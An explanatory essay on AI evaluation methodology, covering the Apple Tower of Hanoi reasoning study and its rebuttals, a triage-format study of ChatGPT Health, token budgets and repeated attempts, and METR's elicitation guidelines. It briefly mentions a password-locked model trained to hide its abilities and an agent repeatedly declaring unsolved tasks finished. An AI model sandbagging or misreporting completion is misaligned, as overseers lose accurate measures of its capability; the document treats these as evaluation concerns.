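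- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, the player moves a stack of N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In *Checker Jumping*, N red and N blue checkers swap ends on a row with one empty space.
- In *River Crossing*, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
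- In *Blocks World*, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

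On the easiest puzzles, the models did about as well or better without reasoning. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but as the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero with or without it. Two other results suggested that the puzzles' length was not the only problem. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same size when the researchers put a correct solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The paper concludes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

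The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper within days. Critics of AI treated it as conclusive evidence that the models could not reason, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025).

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment by Opus and Lawsen (2025) dated 10 June. "C. Opus" was Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, and Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, an American funding organisation. They argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the river crossings had no solution. They also asked several models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Opus and Lawsen admit in a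 footnote that they ran too few trials for firm statistics.

### Did the models run out of room?

The claim about output limits is easy to check. To move a stack of N disks, a player must move the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which gives 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. In the format Apple asked for, a move takes about 10 tokens.

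| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The limit therefore leaves room for at most 12 disks. Apple also instructed the models to write out the full list of moves for any solution they considered while reasoning. A model that wrote one full draft before its final answer would have had room for only 11 disks. But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where a model could have written the whole list 25 times within the limit.

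Opus and Lawsen arrived at a limit of seven or eight disks by assuming that a model had to write out the entire sequence of moves again at every step. At five tokens a move, that would take about 5(2^N − 1)² tokens for N disks. Apple's prompt did not require this. Opus and Lawsen also miscalculated, since their formula allows only six disks in 64,000 tokens. Eight disks would need about 325,000 tokens, yet Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time within a limit of 64,000.

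Opus and Lawsen softened their claim in the second version of their comment. In the first, they wrote that the experiments "systematically exceed" output limits at the points where models failed. In the second, they wrote only that the experiments "risk exceeding" those limits. Counting 10 tokens per move, they now put the limit at 12 or 13 disks and admit that accuracy collapses well before that.

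The position of the first mistake is also evidence against the output limit as the explanation for the collapse. If a model runs out of tokens, its list of moves should be correct up to the point where it stops. In Apple's tests, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks, and accuracy still collapsed.

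A model may also cut its work short long before it reaches any limit. Opus and Lawsen quote one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, took the drop in reasoning as evidence of good judgement. He is quoted by The Decoder as saying that the models recognised they were unlikely to complete thousands of moves without error and looked for another way. This explanation is harder to rule out than a token limit, because a model that has stopped working carefully might still produce a list with an early mistake.

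### What happened when others repeated the puzzles?

To avoid requiring one long answer, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most of those trials, the copies made no illegal moves but shuffled the disks back and forth without reaching a solution.

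Splitting the answer removes the output limit, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

P(success) = p^(2^N − 1)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks about three times in 100,000. This looks like a sudden failure of reasoning, although the model is equally accurate at every move. Raising its accuracy per move to 99.9% would lift the eight-disk score to 77%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first part of a ten-disk solution, varying the number of moves requested and labelling the disks in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as in Apple's study, and the results fitted a mathematical model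 in which small random errors build up.

Shojaee and colleagues had already considered a related objection. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When they turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it failed at about the same sizes or earlier. This doesn't rule out a build-up of errors, because a model without randomness still makes an error whenever the token it rates most likely is wrong. The setting did make a large difference in Blocks World, where R1 failed at four blocks with randomness off, but scored 44.1% at four blocks and did not collapse until 30 with it on.

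A constant error rate cannot be the whole explanation either. A model that typically goes wrong by move 50 has an error rate of around 2% per move, and at that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, and made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Its error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle.

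A system built around a model can get much further. The scaffold in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides the task into small steps, and it solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The result is consistent with Apple's finding about single models working alone, and the researchers accept that such models almost surely fail after enough steps. But it shows that the failure comes from unreliable execution, which engineers can correct from outside the model.

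Apple's team opposed letting models use code. They compared it to a student objecting to doing integration by hand because software can do it instantly, when the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method. The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure how reliably a model follows a long procedure unaided. It is weaker support for a claim about reasoning in general, because the models could write a correct program for a puzzle that they could not work through move by move. But the Tower of Hanoi program appears in many textbooks, so a model may have memorised it, and writing it is little evidence of whether the model could devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

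### The river crossings

The comment's second complaint was correct. A crossing with N pairs and k seats in the boat can be solved only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple's team used a boat with three seats for all puzzles with more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible and no model could have scored above zero on it.

The revised paper drops the impossible puzzles, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on. It argues that the finding still holds because most of the models were already failing at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake on that puzzle as early as the fourth crossing. Neither an output limit nor an unsolvable puzzle can explain those failures.

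They do not hold for every model, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little difficulty with a two-seat boat, which Apple had used for two and three pairs, and did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. It could take 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, but that requires no planning. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent.

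One of the comment's two technical complaints explains part of Apple's data, and the other explains almost none of what remains in the revised paper. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was real for the models Apple tested, and a different model later failed at about the same size. The river crossings are weaker evidence for a barrier common to all such systems, because one model failed at three pairs and another released within months did not.

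### The afterlife of a joke

Lawsen later explained that the comment was a joke and full of errors, The Decoder reported. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's account. Lawsen meant the comment as "obvious satire", but a researcher in the field then pointed out that people regularly submit papers of about that quality to conferences in earnest. The trade publication RCR Wireless had presented the comment as Anthropic's official answer to Apple, and added a correction to its article, *Anthropic fires back*.

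In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, took the confession as a reason to think that Apple's paper "still looks to be basically correct". But the confessing author's intentions don't affect whether six pairs can cross in a three-seat boat, and Apple's team changed their paper on that point.

The faulty token count also kept circulating after the confession. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which appeared in October, repeats the claim that the tokens needed for the Tower of Hanoi grow quadratically because models must write out the full sequence at each step. The second version of the comment had already dropped that claim.

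### ChatGPT Health and the forced letter

A limit on the form of an answer can matter as much as a limit on its length. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI had launched in January, would send people with a medical emergency to hospital. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institution, they wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, or whether someone was playing down the symptoms, to make 16 versions of each scenario, which gave 960 responses.

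ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of the emergencies. It did well on textbook cases such as strokes and worse when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

The prompts were stricter than an ordinary conversation. They required the system to answer with one of four letters, with A for emergency care, to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that these conditions strongly influenced the result.

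Their clearest evidence comes from a single asthma case. They gave five models the same clinical details 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. They also ran a version with all the restrictions of the original template. The table shows how many usable answers recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | All restrictions | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
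| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 12 of 22 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models gave the right advice in their own words but usually chose the wrong letter when forced to pick one. The researchers also tested the other restrictions one at a time on a smaller set of answers, and none made a comparable difference. Averaging the forced-letter scores of all five models would give 48%, which is far from any model's actual score, since each scored either below 25% or 100%.

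The effect was much smaller across all 17 of their scenarios. When they replaced the test conditions with messages like those a patient might type, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. That may overstate the gain over an exam-style test, because the 63.6% comes from prompts in which the researchers had already put the patient's description into everyday language. With more clinical wording, closer to the original study's, the models scored 68.0% under the forced format, about two points below the natural messages.

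The overall gain also does not match the pattern in the asthma test. The two Claude models, which the forced letter had not affected there, improved the most, Sonnet by 14.7 points and Opus by 10.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had gone from 0 to 25 correct answers there, lost 0.6 points. The natural messages differed from the test prompts in several ways, so other differences probably account for much of the improvement.

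Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original study's exact prompts for two emergencies that ChatGPT Health had misjudged, the asthma case and one of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). These results support their paper's title least. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of each case, even though it had to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven versions of the asthma case and nine of the diabetes case. Its diabetes answers were right in all eight versions where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where somebody did. For that model, a reassuring remark in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the answer format.

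They then removed the restrictions from one version of each case. With the original prompt, the five models recommended emergency care in six of ten answers. With only the patient's question left, both AI judges found that recommendation in four of 20 answers, and with an even barer message, in one of 20. The samples are small, and the judges disagreed about three answers. But on the cases ChatGPT Health had got wrong, removing the exam format did not help overall and may have made the advice worse.

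The replication has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested models through APIs and cannot tell how the product would have answered in free text. Claude Opus 4.6 and an OpenAI coding model wrote the 17 scenarios under a clinician's direction, and only a minority closely match the diagnoses in the original study. Every test was a single message, so the model could not ask a question. In the main comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the free-text answers, including their own. The two judges agreed 94.7% of the time, but they could share a bias towards reading cautious wording as a recommendation to seek emergency care.

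The 51.6% figure is therefore still the best available measure of how often ChatGPT Health chose too low a category for those emergencies in January 2026. It does not measure how often the service would have told a patient in conversation to stay at home. To help estimate that, clinicians could read the explanations in the original responses without seeing the letters, then count how many of the failures were in the advice and how many were only in the choice of letter.

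## How much do small budgets and few attempts hide?

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts at a task will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so someone who tries it only three times may wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. A small budget can also mislead, by stopping an attempt that would have succeeded later.

### What can a run of failures rule out?

If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one at which so many failures would happen 5% of the time. That means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or

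p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of this result if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 3% | practically zero |

Ten failures in a row are good evidence against a success rate of 30%, but a model with a 20% success rate would still produce them about one time in nine. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 failures in a row. OpenAI caps some business users at 15 messages a month on its Pro models, so 29 attempts would take them nearly two months, even if they used every message on the same question.

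A 20% success rate is useful only if someone can recognise a success. The chance that at least one of k attempts works, which researchers call *pass@k*, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate for a single attempt. With p at 20% and ten attempts, it is 89%. That helps a programmer whose tests show which version works, but not a patient who gets ten different diagnoses and can't tell which is right.

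The formulas assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but on some tasks a model succeeds or fails on the same problems nearly every time. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked models to write proofs of advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They ran two models three times each on 72 problems, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 problems per run, and 45 if a success in any of the three runs counted, so one failed run was almost as informative as three. But each run had a budget of up to $200 and let the model test and correct its work, which makes it much more than a single try at a chatbot.

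A single attempt can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance work, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks in all five attempts. With the same 67% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 14% of them all five times, so it must have been more reliable on some tasks than on others.

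Comparing two models takes more data than testing one. If each answers 50 questions and gets about half right, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Yet a review of 445 benchmarks found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

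### What does enough testing cost?

Repeating short tasks is cheap. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), an unfunded study, had six models play 68 guessing games each for a total of $363. The slowest model took 25 hours, and waiting time limited the project more than money did. Running the 40 tasks in *CFAgentBench* five times each would cost about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Opus 4.8.

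On long tasks, a small budget can buy very few attempts with some models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 technical tasks, with a limit of three hours per task. The paper estimates from list prices that running every task once cost $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. At the average cost per task, $500 would pay for 134 attempts with hy4, seven with GPT-5.6 Sol or one with Astra. Discounts for repeated text would lower these costs.

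Costs rise steeply with the number of steps because a scaffold usually sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 steps use 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. In the three-hour tests, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions.

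Repeating a test multiplies its cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. The article argues that academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical skill. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier suggests that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Those capabilities then become much cheaper to run, so an expensive test today can show what many people will soon be able to afford.

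### The AISI study of larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured for AISI how much capability the usual limits on budget and attempts hide. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They tested all six on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered ten and five models respectively, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

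| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 jobs on a computer's command line | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 very hard mathematics problems | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 5 million |
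| Cyber CTFs | 71 hacking exercises, each with a hidden text to find | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 100 million |

In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple scaffold. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. This *context compaction* let a run continue past the context window. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

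The researchers ran each task five times in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the model saw only "Your answer has been saved" after each answer. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended when it got full marks.

They then drew a *cumulative success curve*. For each run i, they recorded the best score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i that the model had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as 0 before that point and as s_i from then on:

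S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The height of the curve at budget t is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task. Three succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A test capped at 1 million tokens would have measured a success rate of 20%.

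Estimating performance at several budgets from one long run saves money, but the estimates may not match the results of separate tests. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, points out that people and models may work differently if they are told their budget in advance. A model told it has 10 million tokens might spend the first million exploring, while one told it has only 1 million might go straight for an answer.

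To see whether a curve was still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues measured the growth over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to percentage points per tenfold increase:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They called growth below 1 point weak. This threshold is very low, equivalent to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. Two late successes are enough to pass it on TerminalBench, with 430 runs per model in each condition, and one is enough on FrontierMath. By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the Cyber CTFs were still improving, though not necessarily by much.

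The next table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the cap. The plus-or-minus figures show the spread across models, and the last column converts each gain to a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
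| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On the common scale, TerminalBench looks much more like FrontierMath than like SWE-Bench Pro. Its gain is small mainly because the cap was only 1.4 times the upper end of the usual range. That upper end corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the benchmark's median task has a limit of 15 minutes, so many ordinary tests probably lose more than 1.3 points. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger barely changed the score.

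The choice of starting point can therefore change the headline figure. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. It is unclear from the article whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

Finding the capabilities that small budgets hide is not always expensive. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks tested only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run under the larger limit cost around $10. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a funded research group could afford but a student probably could not.

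### Credit for the best of many answers

The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems, so 11.7 points equals about 1.4 problems. Newer models may also have been trained on these problems, which are public. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so the average poorly predicts the gain for any one model.

The scoring was generous too. A run earned credit if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A user would have had to work out which answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback by the first or last answer, which they consider closer to real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, but did not fall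 on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept the right answers they had found. The findings about larger budgets and separate attempts held under all three scoring rules, so the generous scoring raised the curves more than it changed their shape.

On some benchmarks, letting models resubmit answers raised success more than giving them a larger budget. Success on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 17.3 points between the first answer and the best one. The gain was a little over 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, about 10 on TerminalBench and about 6 on FrontierMath. Most of this gain is separate from the gains from larger budgets, because models could already resubmit within the usual budget. A standard SWE-Bench Pro test that accepts one answer may therefore understate a model's capability considerably, even though doubling the token budget would add almost nothing to the score.

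Correctness feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. It is also least realistic on Humanity's Last Exam, because a person who could tell the model whether its answer was correct would already know the answer and have no need to ask. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions to prevent models from guessing their way to the answer, but a model with a dozen tries at a short answer could still get it right by luck.

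More attempts also give an unreliable grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, graded the exam, so the researchers compared a sample of its decisions with those of two stronger models. It had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones. Grading errors therefore can't explain the gains on the exam.

A tester can also split a budget between separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but raised it by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. A fresh start helps with a question that a model can answer in a page, but on a long programming task, ten short runs may all stop before reaching the difficult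 part.

### Do fixed budgets hide more of newer models?

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the scores of newer models that could have finished those tasks with a larger budget, but doesn't affect older models that would have failed them anyway.

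The June results partly support this. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and they usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the later ones kept improving. But on four of the six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, so a tight budget lowers their scores less on easier tasks.

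Small token budgets can greatly lower estimates of what models can do and how fast they are improving. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models could achieve an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate is 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. These figures come from curves fitted to results on one kind of task.

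Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing two reasons for a larger budget. Extra tokens may let a model think harder about the same problem, or the task may require more work, as a whole program requires more text than a single function. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, may involve both. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on the test and made progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. In either case, a model that fails a test may have stopped because its budget ran out.

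Results from newer models complicate the claim. In the three-hour tests, 42% of all solutions came after the first hour, but GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, found 34 of its 36 solutions within that hour. A one-hour limit would have hurt weaker models more, moving Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. Hy4 typically solved a task in 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but each step took more than two minutes, so its results under a time limit partly reflect the speed of Tencent's service.

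Setting the limit in dollars also changes which models do best. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the main contribution from published computer-science projects and asked 12 models to rebuild it and beat the original. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest budgets and the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest, although the researchers had only a lower bound on DeepSeek's costs. METR describes a similar reversal between AI agents and people, in which agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. It recommends no single measure, but notes that one score at a reasonable budget is enough when extra spending hardly changes the result.

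Making more attempts, rather than longer ones, seems to help newer models less than it helps older models. On all five benchmarks in the AISI study, models released later gained less from splitting a budget across ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

### When is feedback realistic?

Some users can check answers reliably. Mathematicians who write proofs in Lean, for example, can run its checker as often as they like, so a test that withholds the checker is unrealistic for them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% of 230 problems when Arnal and colleagues gave it a single request, with no tools and no chance to revise, and 70.9% when they gave it tools, feedback and up to $200 per problem.

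That comparison changes several things at once, but another experiment separates them. On the 72 problems that Sol had run three times, the researchers kept the $200 budget and the repeated steps but removed both ways of checking work in Lean. The number of solved problems fell from 43 or 44 to four. Nearly all the benefit of the large budget therefore depended on using Lean to detect mistakes.

Automatic checking also raises scores in tests that look more like ordinary work. In the three-hour tests, the software checked the result each time a model declared a task finished and made it continue if the result failed. GPT-6 Astra typically first declared a task finished after seven minutes, and it did so an average of 24 times on each task it never solved. A user without a checker might have accepted the first result. The final score overstates what that user would get, but it fairly describes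 what a company with good automatic tests could get.

Mang and colleagues used a stricter test. Models could see their scores on practice data while they worked, but then had to choose one final version, and only its result on unseen data counted. Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the 48 tasks this way. Because each model attempted each task once, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

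When a checker exists, failed attempts cost money but do little other harm, so the useful measure is cost per success. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March study, calculates this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If a $10 run works 5% of the time, each solution costs $200, which may be cheap for a serious security flaw but far too expensive for a spreadsheet formula. In both organisations' tests, the cost per success fell as the budget increased, then rose again because the extra steps went to runs that had already gone wrong. Without a checker, someone still has to find the right answer among the 20 that $200 buys.

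## How much do prompts, tools and setup change the result?

A generous budget doesn't help if the scoring program rejects correct answers or the model's tools don't work. A casual tester records a failure where a skilled evaluator would read what the model did, work out what went wrong, and repair the test if the fault lay there. In 2022, adding one sentence to the prompt could roughly quadruple a model's score on school mathematics. Recent models gain much less from such additions, but the choice of scaffold, or of the company that runs the model, can still change a score by ten points or more.

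### METR's procedure

In 2024 METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities, written mainly for tests of whether a model can carry out tasks on its own. The aim is a score that represents what the model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set, which the evaluator may study freely, and a test set for the final score.
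2. Equip the model properly. At a minimum it needs room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and some way to handle tasks too long for its context window. Evaluators should also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further, so that it follows instructions and uses its tools.
3. Run the development tasks, read the failures and sort them by cause.
4. Fix what can be fixed and repeat. The evaluator may stop once no spurious failures remain and the major causes of failure have had attention, or at least the top five if new ones keep appearing.
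5. Run the test set, repair any spurious failures there, and leave the real ones alone.
6. Write down why each imperfect test run fell short, so that a third party can check the explanation against the transcript.

| Cause of failure | METR's examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious*: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly every task | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the scoring program is wrong | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
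| *Real*: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or forgets the goal | Leave as a failure |
| *Trade-off*: a fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair, or leave as a failure after trying to fix it on the development set |

How an evaluator treats spurious failures can change a score considerably. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 test tasks, and ten of its 30 failures are spurious. If the evaluator counts those ten as failures, the score is 40%. If the evaluator fixes and reruns them and six succeed, the score is 52%. Counting all ten as successes gives 60%, which is probably too high, because a model whose run crashed might have failed anyway.

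METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three causes form natural groups. It suggests testing the whole procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should get the same score from that model with or without the password.

### Classifying one failed run

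METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes several runs in which the scoring code disqualified correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR's guidelines always treat failures caused by bugs as spurious, and the tester rescored those runs.

Another failure, by Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, is harder to classify. The model made a four-step plan to find a solution, concluded only at the fourth step that the solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

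An evaluator would first check how many tokens were left, because submitting the existing work was reasonable if the model had no budget to start again. If plenty were left, the evaluator would then check whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot the mistake. Here they could, since the model itself had identified the weakness, which suggests the failure was spurious. A pattern of similar mistakes across runs would also suggest this, but METR mentions only one case.

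The last check is whether a simple fix would work across all runs. Telling the model to start again whenever a solution looks weak might fix this run but cause it to abandon sound plans in others. This failure is best classed as a trade-off, a category in which METR's guidelines include both giving up on an approach too easily and sticking with a bad one too long. The evaluator could try the instruction on the development tasks and keep it if the overall score rises. If the same failure still occurs on the test set, it counts against the model.

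### Later protocols and the need for held-out tasks

AISI gives its research teams a checklist for elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They look for "egregious failures", work through the prompting techniques that might help, and report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so two evaluators who follow the checklist may still find different configurations.

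The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES advises evaluators to do small trial runs before a full one and to read the transcripts of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. Professional evaluators sometimes have help that the public lacks. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR analysed the model's reasoning traces and relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation.

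Tinkering with the setup can also inflate a score. METR describes a browsing tool that fails to display part of one website. Extra code for that site would solve the task but help with almost nothing else, so METR classes the problem as a trade-off even though it looks like a bug. An evaluator who made twenty such repairs while looking at the test questions would get a high score that was a poor guide to performance on new tasks. METR therefore treats a development score far above the test score as a warning sign.

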